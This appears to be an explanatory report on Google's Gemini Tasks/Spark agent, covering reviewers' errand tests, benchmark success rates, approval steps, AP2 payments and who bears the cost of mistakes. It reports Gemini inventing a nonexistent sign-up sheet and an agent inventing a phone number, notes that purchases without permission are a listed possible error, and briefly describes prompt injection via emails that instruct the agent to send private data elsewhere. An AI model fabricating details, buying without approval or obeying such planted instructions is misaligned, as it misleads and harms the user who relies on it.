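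Owners have reasons to opt out and reasons not to. A garage that opts out may lose the appointment to a competitor that didn't. But Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026) warns that if an employee gives a vague answer, such as "I'd have to check with the owner", Google's summary may pass that on to the customer, who then picks a business that gave a clear price. Some people who work with small businesses also regret losing the conversation with the customer, in which an owner could ask questions and build some trust. If a business opts out, Gemini can't book there by phone, however well it handles conversation.

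### What decides whether a booking is finished?

| Errand | Where Gemini stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant for a family day out (TechRadar) | Table reserved, or waiting for approval | Finished or handed back; the account is ambiguous |
| Museum tickets for the same day (TechRadar) | Purchase prepared, waiting for approval | Handed back ready for approval |
| Child's library card (TechRadar) | Final page of the form, waiting for approval | Handed back ready for approval |
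| Trip planning (The Verge) | Favourable verdict on the planning | Not placed, as a plan is not a booking |
| Car service by phone (Newsroom America, Google's own example) | Appointment in the calendar | Finished, by Google's account |
| Finding a toy by phone (Tom's Guide, calls through Search) | After locating the toy | Finished, but not a test of Tasks |

The museum ticket and library card errands both stopped when Gemini needed the user's approval. Nothing in the article suggests that either website blocked Gemini or that Gemini got stuck. As with the television, the results therefore reflect when the reviewer stopped at least as much as what Gemini can do.

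Because the user gives approval before the call, Gemini can finish a phone booking if the business takes the call, offers something the user's instructions allow and doesn't want a card number. A routine car service is a good fit, since garages don't usually ask for a deposit and one morning is often as good as another. A Saturday dinner for eight at a popular restaurant is harder to book this way, because the restaurant is more likely to want a deposit and less likely to have a table at the right time. The user can still save some effort by having Gemini ask which times are free and how much the deposit is, then booking the table themselves.

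## How well does it manage schedules, email and repeated jobs?

Gemini has impressed reviewers most with jobs that stay inside Gmail, Calendar and Drive, where no shop or restaurant has to cooperate. It can find the right spreadsheet or booking from very little information, and it usually produces something useful within minutes. Most of its mistakes are small, such as a wrong link or a missing item, but they are common enough that the user has to read the result before relying on it.

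### Three requests borrowed from Google's demo

At I/O in May, Woodward had Gemini do several office and household jobs on stage. Later that month, Peters (2026) tried similar jobs at home for The Verge article *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*. Google provided free access but didn't choose the files and emails Gemini worked with, so this was a better test than the demo.

Peters first asked Gemini for a draft email telling his wife the household's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. He didn't give her name, and the budget spreadsheet didn't have "budget" in its file name. Gemini found her address and the spreadsheet, averaged the monthly totals and put a draft in Gmail. The draft greeted her by her first name, which isn't in her email address, and ended with a sign-off the couple use only with each other.

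Peters was amazed, and the figures came from the right source. However, Gemini included May's total in the average before the month was over. If a family spent $800 in each of the first four months and $600 so far in May, this method would give an average of $760 instead of $800. Peters doesn't say whether the email included a note about the problem.

The next request, which copied Woodward's questions about a block party, went badly. Gemini made a table of what each friend or relative would bring and called it a "highly realistic reference". It also made an ugly slide deck about city permits and drafted an email that mentioned a shared sign-up sheet that didn't exist. When Peters asked for the sheet, Gemini took a few minutes to create it and add the link to the draft.

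This test was slightly unfair because Peters wasn't planning a party, so Gemini had no real plans to find. But Gemini could have asked who was coming. Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements up to 17 November, has no entry on invented details. Newer models may invent details less often, but no reviewer seems to have repeated the test.

Peters then asked for three things at once: a hot pink calendar event each month before his wife's birthday, a draft email to the family about the first episode of the latest season of the TV show *Taskmaster*, and a document on getting a toddler ready for preschool. Gemini asked for access to his contacts, which he refused, and finished about four minutes later. It might be quicker now, since *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported Google's claim in July that Spark had become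 over 50% faster.

Gemini put the calendar events on the right days. Its email named the right episode but linked to a trailer, and Gemini left Peters's wife off the list of recipients. It may have left her off because it was refused access to contacts, although it had found her address for the grocery email. Google hasn't announced a fix for wrong links.

Only Peters could open the preschool checklist, and Gemini said it couldn't give his wife access. Google has partly fixed this: since 14 July, Gemini has been able to edit documents that the user already shares with someone. But in August, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* listed searching, reading, renaming and deleting Drive files, but not sharing them. Peters would probably still have to share the checklist by hand.

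### A birthday party, a packing list and a teenager's summer

In *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*, an article for the technology magazine WIRED, Rogers asked Gemini in one sentence for help with an upcoming birthday. According to *Hands-On With Gemini Spark*, which reprints most of the article, Gemini found Rogers's real reservation at a karaoke bar. In a couple of minutes, it wrote a five-page plan with the address, venue rules, nearby restaurants, email invitations and a guest list.

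The guest list amused Rogers because it described a live-in boyfriend as a "close friend and frequent companion". Gemini got the relationship wrong but still put him first on the list, which reflected his importance as a guest. It relied on travel history and emails, which can show that two people often travel together without stating that they are a couple. The mistake is harmless in a private plan, but it would be embarrassing if the phrase appeared in an invitation.

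Gemini also left Rogers off the list. It suggested 15 guests, the most the karaoke room could hold. If that limit includes the host, the list is one guest too long. Google's release notes don't mention a fix for either mistake.

In TechCrunch's review, *I put Google’s 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work*, Gemini researched a day trip well. It checked the weather and the event details, found that the event didn't allow dogs, and suggested sensible things to pack, including an umbrella for possible showers. The reviewer wanted the list in Google Keep, Google's note-taking app, but Gemini couldn't use Keep and offered a document or an email instead. Google fixed this on 29 June by connecting Gemini to Keep and Google Tasks.

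In the other example, Gemini searched for summer activities for a teenager but left out the costs and dates. The activities matched the teenager's interests, and Gemini worked out how far each one was from home because the reviewer didn't want to drive more than about 30 minutes. Google hasn't mentioned the omission in its updates since then. A user can avoid it by saying what the list is for, such as choosing a July camp on a $300 budget.

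### Jobs that repeat every week

Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists three triggers for a repeated job: a set time, the arrival of an email that matches a filter, and news on a topic the user wants to follow.

TechCrunch's reviewer asked Gemini for a summary every Friday of the five newsletter articles most worth reading, with links. Gemini chose well but returned only four because it interpreted the request as "4-5". The link opened a Google redirect page that didn't forward to the article, so the reviewer had to click again. Google hasn't announced a fix for either fault.

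One missing article hardly matters, but Gemini will repeat a misreading like this every Friday until the user corrects it. The user can catch the mistake early by choosing "Run now", which runs a new schedule immediately.

The same reviewer's weekend planner worked better. Gemini combined a web search with local newsletters from the reviewer's inbox and offered to add events to the calendar. It found the annual Beaver Queen Pageant, which the reviewer hadn't known about. Adding an event still took a reply and a click to confirm, but that was less work than reading all the sources. Google says it improved monitoring of local events and other topics on 30 June, after this test.

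A schedule that works at first can still go wrong later:

- Gemini skips a scheduled job if the user has reached the account's usage limit or already has 15 tasks running.
- If the user deletes an old task conversation, its schedules disappear too.
- Schedules stay in the time zone where the user created them, so a 7 am briefing set up in New York arrives at 4 am in Los Angeles.

Start times are also approximate, and Google advises against using schedules for urgent jobs such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Popular concert tickets may sell out during a ten-minute delay that would hardly matter for a weekly reading list.

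### Complaints, bills and school flyers

In *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*, Singh (2026) describes using Gemini in August to complain to Amazon about a defective mattress. Given only the product name, Gemini found the order in Gmail, found a customer support address and drafted the complaint. Singh only had to read and send it, and estimated that doing the whole task by hand would have taken at least 15 minutes.

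The address was probably the most valuable part, since companies often hide their contact details to steer customers towards a chatbot. It also most needs checking, because an old address can look convincing in a draft. Singh doesn't say whether Amazon replied.

Google's own example of household paperwork is more ambitious. Newsroom America reports that Woodward had Gemini examine past statements after an unexpected $389 electricity bill. Gemini attributed the bill to the heat pump, which was switching on at around 4 pm, when electricity was expensive. This is plausible, but an ordinary monthly bill doesn't show which appliance used the power, so Gemini must have had more detailed data or made an educated guess. If Woodward changed the heat pump's timer, the next bill would help test the diagnosis.

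Since 17 November, users in the US have also been able to text Gemini a photo of a school flyer, or forward it school emails, and have it add the dates to their calendar. The TechCrunch reviewer had wished in May for a way to text it. According to Releasebot, Gemini replies to forwarded emails only to the user, not to everyone on the thread. This could save parents a lot of copying, but nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of it.

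The table uses the same standard for these errands as for the shopping and booking tests. When the user asked only for a draft, the draft counts as the result.

| Errand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery email (Peters) | Finished | Right data, though the average included part of May |
| Block-party plan (Peters) | Failed | Cited a sheet that didn't exist; Gemini made it on request |
| Birthday reminders (Peters) | Finished | Right days, nearly the right pink |
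| *Taskmaster* email (Peters) | Failed | Linked to a trailer |
| Preschool checklist (Peters) | Finished | Document made, but Gemini couldn't share it |
| Birthday party (Rogers) | Finished, with mistakes | Useful plan, but no host on the guest list |
| Packing list (TechCrunch) | Failed | Good list, but not in Keep |
| Summer activities (TechCrunch) | Finished | Matched the request, which didn't mention costs or dates |
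| Newsletter summary (TechCrunch) | Failed | Four articles instead of five |
| Weekend events (TechCrunch) | Finished | Found events the reviewer would have missed |
| Mattress complaint (Singh) | Handed back ready for approval | Singh sent the email |

The reviewers mostly liked this feature, although it failed four times out of eleven. They could fix most of the failures in a minute or two by replacing a link or asking again, whereas they would have to return a wrong television to the shop.

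### Why is this work easier?

The most obvious advantage is that Gemini connects directly to the data, so it doesn't have to use a website's buttons and sign-in pages. Singh considers this Spark's biggest strength because other AI tools often need a complex setup to reach the same files.

Gemini also works better when the user's Google account holds a lot of data. Peters had used Google for around two decades, so Gemini had plenty of emails to learn a private sign-off from. Someone who keeps a budget on paper and messages their family on WhatsApp should expect much less.

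A user's own calendar has no bot blockers or sales pitches, but email is less safe because anyone who knows the address can send a message. Google warns that an email or document may contain instructions that the agent can see but the user can't, such as to send private information elsewhere. This is called prompt injection. The danger is greater for a job that starts whenever an email arrives, because the user may not be watching. Gemini is designed to ask before it sends a message, which should stop some of these attacks if the user reads the request carefully.

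Most mistakes in these services are also easy to reverse. Gemini's confirmation includes a link to the item it changed, which the user can follow to correct the document or delete the event. Emails are an exception once somebody has read them.

None of the reviewers reports letting Gemini send an email, although Google says it can. None reports asking it to arrange a meeting between several people either, although 9to5Google listed that among its abilities at launch. So their results are good evidence that Gemini can find information and write drafts, but weak evidence that it can manage a busy calendar.

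### What still goes wrong?

Gemini often misses things that the user wants but doesn't say, such as the price of a summer activity or the host's own place at a party. Access to more emails doesn't necessarily solve this, because people rarely write down what seems obvious to them. Gemini could ask, as it did about the charger's wattage, but each question makes the job less automatic.

Invented details are more dangerous than missing ones because they make an email look finished. Neighbours who read about a sign-up sheet that doesn't exist will go looking for it. The risk is probably highest when the account holds little information about the subject, as with Peters's imaginary party.

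Gemini could easily have caught several of the other errors by counting the articles, opening the links and looking for the sign-up sheet before saying it was done. Singh found in August that Spark checked its own work but still missed some defects, and that a rival agent, Perplexity Computer, was much better at checking its work. Spark was then running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google has since moved free users to Hydrogen and given paying subscribers a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, so Spark's checking may have improved.

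Until a reviewer shows that it has, the user has to check its work, which uses up some of the time saved. Peters kept watching Gemini or reading its notifications while it worked, and could have done every job by hand, only more slowly. Google added more detail to the notifications on 13 July, which should make it easier to leave Gemini alone until it needs an answer.

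## How often would it succeed if the errands were repeated?

Nobody seems to have published a success rate for Gemini Tasks. The reviews cover only a few errands and describe one try at each, which is too little to calculate one from. Researchers have measured other AI agents on real websites, but with older Gemini models and different software. In the test closest to real errands, the best Gemini model completed 19% of the tasks on its own. Gemini Tasks probably does better than that today, but it isn't clear how much better.

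### What can a few tries show?

If Peters had requested the *Taskmaster* email ten times, Gemini might have linked to the wrong video once or all ten times. A single try can't show which. If the error is occasional, it's worth trying again, but if Gemini makes it every time, users are better off finding the link themselves.

An agent that completes eight errands out of eight may still fail often. An agent with a true success rate of 69% would do this about one time in twenty, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight straight successes therefore rule out only success rates below about 69%. Ruling out rates below 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

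Mixed results make the success rate even harder to estimate. Gemini failed four of the eleven office and household errands that reviewers described. If those errands were a random sample, the true success rate could be from about 31% to 89%. Measuring a rate near 70% to within ten percentage points would take about 80 errands.

Reviewers' errands aren't a random sample, though. Reviewers tend to choose jobs that are quick, safe and interesting to read about, so an article is more likely to cover a television comparison than an insurance claim. Google also has some influence over who writes the early reviews because it gives some reviewers free access, but Peters was still quite critical in places.

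Combining the reviews doesn't solve the problem either. The model kept changing between May and November, so a success rate based on all the reviews would mix results from different versions rather than measure any one of them.

### How small errors add up

Buying a charger might take 20 steps, such as opening the shop's site, searching, choosing a colour and entering the address. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the errand fail, it will complete about 67% of such errands (0.98²⁰). At 95% per step, it will complete about 36%.

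An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors cuts the chance of a lasting error at each step from 2% to 1%, and it finishes 82% of its errands. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 96%. Repairing half of the errors helps as much as making half as many, so Singh's complaint in August that Spark checks its own work poorly is important.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. If the agent leaves out a postcode, the shop's form will probably show a warning, but the shop will accept an order for the wrong shoe size.

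An agent can also notice an error and still not fix it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Gemini 3 Flash had to set up a poll on the scheduling site Doodle. It sent an invalid command, received an error message, and then kept sending almost the same command. This took up 125 of its 163 turns, and it ran out of time without creating the poll.

### Tests on real websites

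ClawBench tests agents on a fixed set of tasks on real websites and scores them all by the same rule. It's the most relevant live-site benchmark for errands because its tasks include purchases, reservations and applications. The researchers asked people which websites they used and what they did there, then had a person complete each task to provide a reference answer.

The agents worked on the real sites, but software blocked the final browser request that would have placed the order or sent the form. The researchers could still examine what the agent had tried to submit. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared each run with the person's run and marked it as a pass or a fail.

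Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the eight models tested, passing 33.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash passed 19.0%, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 9.8%. On the 16 shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed about 19% and Sonnet about 62%. Gemini 3 Flash took a median of 12 minutes per task, compared with about four and a half minutes for a person.

These scores probably underestimate Gemini Tasks, partly because the models are old. ClawBench also counts it as a failure when an agent fills a cart correctly and stops for approval, which is what Gemini Tasks is supposed to do. The tested agents started with a fresh browser, while Gemini Tasks can use accounts the user has already logged into. On the other hand, the researchers made the test easier by leaving out tasks that required a code sent by phone or an identity check.

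The older Online-Mind2Web has more tasks, but most involve finding information rather than ordering or booking anything. In April 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?* reported that most agents completed only about 30% of them, according to human judges. By October, the best of 22 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had reached 42.3%. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reports higher scores for a model built to operate browsers, 69.0% on the official leaderboard and 65.7% as measured by the company Browserbase.

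Scores are much higher now. Steel's *Online Mind2Web*, a collection of published results, lists an agent from the company Browser Use at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%. Steel warns that the two companies used different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Google gave a similar warning about another benchmark, WebVoyager, because companies had run it on different dates and left out different tasks.

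A high score on Online-Mind2Web doesn't guarantee success with errands. GPT-5.4 scored high on it but passed only 6.5% of the tasks in ClawBench. ClawBench's harder tasks must explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.4 also ran in different software on ClawBench and often stopped early, with a median of four browser actions per task. Neither score is a good measure of its ability to run errands.

The newest of these benchmarks, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the research that comes before a purchase or booking. In one task, agents had to find a bag under $75 that was suitable for a full day of backpacking. They had to deliver a recommendation, plan or file with sources, but didn't have to buy anything. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 54.55%. The best agents passed only 48% of the tasks that involved comparing options.

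| Benchmark | Tasks | Last step | Judge | Best score | Best Gemini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 on 136 sites | Usually finding information | People or AI, depending on the tester | 97.0% (Browser Use, with its own AI judge) | 69.0% (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) |
| ClawBench | 153 on 144 sites | Agent submits, but software blocks the request | AI, with human checks | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 19.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
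| EverydayBench | 77 on the live web | Agent delivers a plan, table or other file | AI, after checking the cited pages | 54.55% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) | No Gemini model tested |

No Gemini 4 model seems to have a public score on these benchmarks. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Hydrogen as a model for "reliable agentic workflows", but that launch slogan is no substitute for a measured success rate. The closest substitute is still Gemini 4's score in Visa's shopping experiment.

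### How automatic judges overstate success

AI judges are popular because they cost much less than paying people to watch thousands of runs. But they can score runs too highly, especially if they only check whether the agent reached the end.

The newer version of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, which has 130 tasks, checks separately whether an agent sent the right kind of final request and whether the contents were correct. An order sent to the wrong address would pass the first check but fail the second. In May 2026, the leaderboard listed one agent, which had sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks. The judge approved the contents in only 24 of them. Counting every submission as a success would have raised the agent's score from 18% to 48%.

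A judge may also accept claims it hasn't checked. Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 runs with three versions of their judge. The full version, which compared the agent's claims with the web pages it cited, gave an average mark of 50%. A judge with one standard prompt for all tasks gave 61%, and one that used only each task's marking guide gave 67%. When the researchers planted errors in the agents' work, the full version still missed about one in eleven.

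ClawBench's judge was too lenient when it passed a run on the charity site Make-A-Wish, since the agent had invented a phone number. It was arguably too strict about a McDonald's order on DoorDash. The agent added a 20-piece box of McNuggets, as requested, but the judge counted this against it because the person in the model answer had bought two boxes of ten. The run still deserved to fail because the agent never placed a valid order.

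The judge was slightly stricter overall than the human reviewers, passing 51 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs while they passed 53. They disagreed on 10 runs, so they passed 47 of the same runs, which makes Sonnet's score fairly trustworthy.

The results for GPT-5.4 are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues report 85% agreement between the judge and the human reviewers. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run without looking would have agreed with the reviewers 92% of the time, so agreement is a poor measure of a judge's quality when the agent nearly always fails.

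Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building simulated businesses for the agent to use. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 tasks in such businesses, including retail and travel, where software checks whether the agent changed the right records without side effects.

### Would a second try help?

If failures are random, a second try is a good idea. An agent that succeeds 67% of the time, independently on each try, will succeed at least once in two tries 89% of the time. But the same 67% could come from an agent that always succeeds at two-thirds of errands and always fails at the rest, in which case trying again is a waste of time.

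Failures seem to cluster in particular tasks. All eight models in ClawBench failed on the same 68 of the 153 tasks. The models' scores imply that this would have happened on only about 31 tasks if all the tasks had been equally hard and the models had failed independently.

Repeated runs of a single agent support this too. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash attempted the same shopping tasks three times in a simulated shop. It scored 47.6%, 49.7% and 46.0%, which is consistent with a set of 187 tasks. If each task had been a coin toss, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) would have been about 3.7 points, but it was 1.9. Three runs are too few to be sure, but three other versions of the agent also varied by only 1.2 to 2.1 points. So Gemini 3 Flash probably succeeded and failed at many of the same tasks each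 time.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites include both what the agent couldn't do and what the site didn't allow. In either case, the user may do better to try another shop, or to complete the difficult step themselves and let Gemini continue. Checking that the first order didn't go through before trying again can prevent the purchase of a second charger.

The result of a successful errand can go out of date while the user decides what to do. Huang and colleagues saved one set of agents' answers and rescored them later against the same web pages. The average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30, because prices and other details had changed. Users who wait a few days before paying may need to check a recommendation again, especially for flights and hotel rooms.

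### From a model's score to Gemini Tasks

A language model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it. In EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort passed 22% of tasks in the Goose harness but only 13% in the Qwen Code harness. The difference can be small. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another, but running all the tasks cost $1,577 in the first and $246 in the second.

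A benchmark score for Hydrogen would be useful, but it wouldn't be the success rate of Gemini Tasks, because Gemini Tasks has its own harness. A test with a bare browser also leaves out its connected apps, its phone calls and the user's help.

Google's models have improved since ClawBench. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a score of 78.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on OSWorld, a test of general computer use in a simulated environment. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.1. The newer model also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in ClawBench, but its success rate on errands could still be far from 33%, because a model's results can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.4, for example, came close to a perfect score on one web test and did very poorly on another.

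### Is it better than rival agents?

A fair comparison would give each agent the same errands, and reviewers don't seem to have published such a test for Gemini Tasks. Singh used both Spark and Perplexity Computer extensively, but doesn't say whether Perplexity also tried the mattress complaint. Singh's judgement that Perplexity checks its work better is a useful opinion from an experienced user, but it doesn't measure how often either agent succeeds.

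Singh gives plausible reasons for the difference. Perplexity Computer can divide a job among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, while Spark must use whichever Gemini model Google provides. Perplexity also connected to many more third-party work services, including Salesforce and Microsoft 365.

Comparisons between the underlying models give mixed results. In ClawBench, Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OSWorld-2.0, a newer test of computer use, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4%, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. Both Gemini models are older than Gemini 4, which tied for first in Visa's experiment.

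## Why does it hand back the last step, and who pays for a mistake?

Gemini usually stops before the last step because Google built it to get the user's approval first. This helps explain why so many of the tests ended at a full cart or a completed form. If a purchase still goes wrong, the user will probably bear the loss unless the shop takes the item back or the bank reverses the charge.

Gemini may also hand back a step because of a fault or because a website blocks it, and the user may not be able to tell why. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists asking the user to take over a step that Gemini can normally do as a possible mistake. A reviewer therefore can't assume that Google intended the request, but comparing the step with those that Google deliberately leaves to the user can help.

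### Which actions need approval?

The table combines that help page with the October version of Google's instructions for Spark. Both apply to Gemini Tasks because it uses auto browse when it works in the user's own Chrome.

| Action | What Google designed Gemini to do |
|---|---|
| Start a browsing task | Show a plan and ask before starting |
| Send a message, change the user's data or submit a form | Ask, then do it |
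| Schedule an event through a website | Ask, then do it |
| Open a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | Ask, then open it |
| Sign in with Google or a saved password | Ask for permission, then sign in |
| Enter a password or card number by hand | Pause so that the user can type it |
| Accept terms of service or create an account | Possibly ask the user to take over |
| Make a purchase | Ask and then buy, or ask the user to take over |

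According to the Spark instructions, Gemini completes a purchase once the user confirms it. According to the auto browse page, however, Gemini may ask the user to do the step of "finalizing financial transactions." Gemini could therefore buy a charger one day and leave the last step of the same purchase to the user the next, without anything having broken. This fits Rijo's report that, according to Google, the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

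Paying, accepting terms and creating an account all commit the user to another company. If the user clicks the button, there is little doubt about who agreed. That is probably one reason Google leaves these steps to the user, even though an agent could easily click "I accept".

Someone using Gemini to buy from an unfamiliar shop might have to approve four requests: its use of Chrome, its plan, a sign-in and the purchase. Only the last request is likely to show the final price, so it deserves the most attention.

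Google doesn't guarantee that Gemini will always ask for confirmation. It says Gemini "aims to" do so, and its list of possible mistakes includes completing a purchase without permission. None of the reviewers reported this, but they hardly tested purchases.

### What can the user approve in advance?

The most useful advance setting is the spending cap. Steele reports that users can set a budget, and that Gemini still needs a person's approval before it gives out payment details or private account information. So even when a purchase falls under a $60 cap, the user still decides whether to make it.

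It isn't clear whether the spending cap includes delivery and tax, or whether it applies to each order or the whole task. If it applied to each order, an agent with a $60 cap could spend $180 in three orders. Until Google or a reviewer settles this, users can put the limit in the request, for example "no more than $60 in total, including delivery and tax".

Users can also approve sign-ins through Google Password Manager in advance, without sharing the password with Gemini. Chrome's settings list the approved sites under "Gemini can sign in for you", where users can remove any of them. Approving sign-ins in advance avoids an interruption on each visit, but users lose a chance to notice that Gemini has gone to the wrong shop.

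Scheduled tasks are riskier because they may run while the user is asleep or offline. Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive. A monthly order of cat food would presumably fill the cart and wait for the user to approve the purchase, rather than go through automatically like a subscription.

The technical rules behind the payments allow more independence than this. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced a version of the protocol for payments made while the user is absent, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Gemini Tasks could eventually work this way, but Google currently says it pauses before clicking "Buy".

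### How does a payment work?

According to Newsroom America, purchases in Gemini Tasks use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for showing that a user authorised an agent's payment. Google Cloud describes AP2 as a "trust layer" on top of existing payment systems. The money still moves through ordinary card networks.

Suppose a user asks for a desk lamp and sets a cap of $60. Gemini finds one that costs $55 with delivery and tax. The AP2 specification and an explanation by Eco, a payments company, describe roughly the following steps:

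1. The shop creates a checkout that fixes the lamp, the terms and the $55 total, and signs it digitally. The signature lets other parties detect any later change.
2. The user sees this checkout and approves both the order and the payment.
3. The approval produces two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the order, and the payment mandate authorises a payment of $55 from a particular card.
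4. Gemini sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the service that looks after the user's card details (presumably Google Pay here). The card network may check it too. If everything is in order, Gemini receives a payment credential.
5. Gemini gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order matches the one it created, then asks its payment processor to collect the money.
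6. Once the processor has accepted or rejected the payment, a signed receipt goes to Gemini, the credential provider and possibly the card network.

For supported American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards, the credential is a payment token, a number that stands in for the card number. The card network matches the token to the real card, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge. The shop never needs the real number, so thieves who later break into its records find a token that may be useless anywhere else.

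The shop sees the checkout mandate because it needs proof of what the user ordered. According to AP2's overview, the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the networks and the shop's payment processor. The documentation for UCP, a common format for shop checkouts, adds that the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the shop's signature. If the shop raised the price afterwards, it would no longer match what was signed, and the user can't easily deny having approved the original price.

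These are the protocol's rules, but nobody outside Google seems to have checked how closely a real purchase follows them. The published accounts of Woodward's charger purchase mention Google Pay and a discount code, but not the records that Gemini and the shop exchanged.

### What if the price rises at checkout?

If the lamp's total rises from $55 to $58 before Gemini pays, Gemini would need a new approval under AP2's rules for a user who is present. The new total is still under the cap, but the user approved $55, and the signed record is for that amount.

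If the total rises to $64, it is also above the cap. Gemini should stop and let the user decide whether to raise the limit, choose another lamp or give up. A user who has gone to bed will find the errand unfinished in the morning, which is annoying but better than a surprise charge.

A user who authorises a purchase in advance signs a set of limits instead of a finished order. The limits might include a $60 budget, a list of allowed shops and a description of acceptable lamps. The agent can then accept the $58 total without asking, because it is within the budget. It still has to record the exact order and amount, so anyone checking the payment would see that a $64 total broke the limit.

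Agentic checkout, an existing Google Pay feature, follows the stricter rule. The user confirms a total, and Google says that if the final price is higher, the purchase won't go through and the user will get a notification. Gemini Tasks may work the same way, but the two features aren't identical. As of June, agentic checkout couldn't use promo codes, whereas Gemini used one for Woodward's charger.

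### Where does the receipt go?

A new Google Wallet page called Agents shows Gemini's purchases, receipts and delivery updates. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) found that the page requires a US payment profile, which suggests that purchases through Gemini Tasks are limited to the US for now. On 19 November, Android users could open the page only in a web browser, while the iPhone app already included it.

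The page is a convenient place to look for purchases the user doesn't remember approving. It is less useful for checking the item, because a receipt doesn't show whether the right one arrived.

An error message during checkout can leave the user unsure whether the order went through. For purchases made in Gemini's ordinary chat, Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* recommends checking the list of orders and then waiting for an email from the shop. This is sensible advice for Tasks too. Removing an order from that list doesn't cancel it.

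### Who pays for the wrong lamp?

Google tells users on its auto browse page, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes". The sentence also mentions unexpected purchases, and Google repeats it in the instructions for screen automation. Users therefore shouldn't expect Google to refund a bad purchase, although a help page can't settle every legal question and doesn't bind the user's bank.

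Google sends customers to the shop for returns and problems with an item, whether they bought it through agentic checkout or in Gemini's chat. How much a mistake costs the user therefore depends heavily on the shop's returns policy. If the lamp costs $55 and return postage is $8, the user pays $8 and has to go to the post office. If the shop sold it as a final sale, the user may lose the full $55.

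The bank comes in if the shop refuses to help, and the outcome depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Did the user authorise the payment? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a cart with the wrong lamp in it | Yes | Return it to the shop |
| The shop sent a different lamp, or nothing | Yes, but for the lamp in the order | Ask the shop, then dispute the charge |
| Gemini bought a lamp without asking, or exceeded the cap | Arguable | Ask the shop, then the bank; the result is uncertain |
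| A thief used the card | No | Report it to the bank |

US law is clearest about charges made by a thief. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also sets a $50 limit for debit cards, but that can rise to $500 or more if the user reports the loss late. Visa and Mastercard generally promise their US cardholders zero liability for unauthorised purchases.

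If a shop charges a credit card for goods it didn't deliver as agreed, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets the customer dispute the charge in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. This right applies no matter who clicked "Buy", but it doesn't help if the shop delivered exactly what Gemini ordered.

### Might the bank refuse?

An episode of Kim Komando's technology show, *Google shops for you* (2026), warns that "your bank may not cover what an AI agent does with your account". Its summary names no bank and gives no example of a refused claim. Google's position sounds more reassuring. Steele and Newsroom America both report that card protections still apply to Gemini's purchases.

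Both statements can be true, because they may refer to different problems. A card's purchase protection typically covers theft or accidental damage, while a bank's fraud protection covers payments that the customer didn't authorise. Neither normally covers a customer who approved the wrong lamp, whether the customer or the AI chose it.

The warning is most plausible when Gemini goes beyond its instructions. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a purchase is unauthorised only if the buyer had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority means the cardholder gave others good reason to believe the buyer was acting for them. A user who has connected a card to Gemini and asked it to shop has arguably given others that reason.

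Under regulators' rules for debit cards, someone who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the bank that the relative no longer had permission. A bank could treat Gemini like the relative. A customer could reply that software isn't a person, and that a signed $60 limit is much clearer evidence than a spoken agreement.

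The reply might not succeed. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The two sides would be arguing about whether a purchase above the cap is attributable to the user. Even AP2's specification describes liability as ambiguous when an agent pays through systems built for people.

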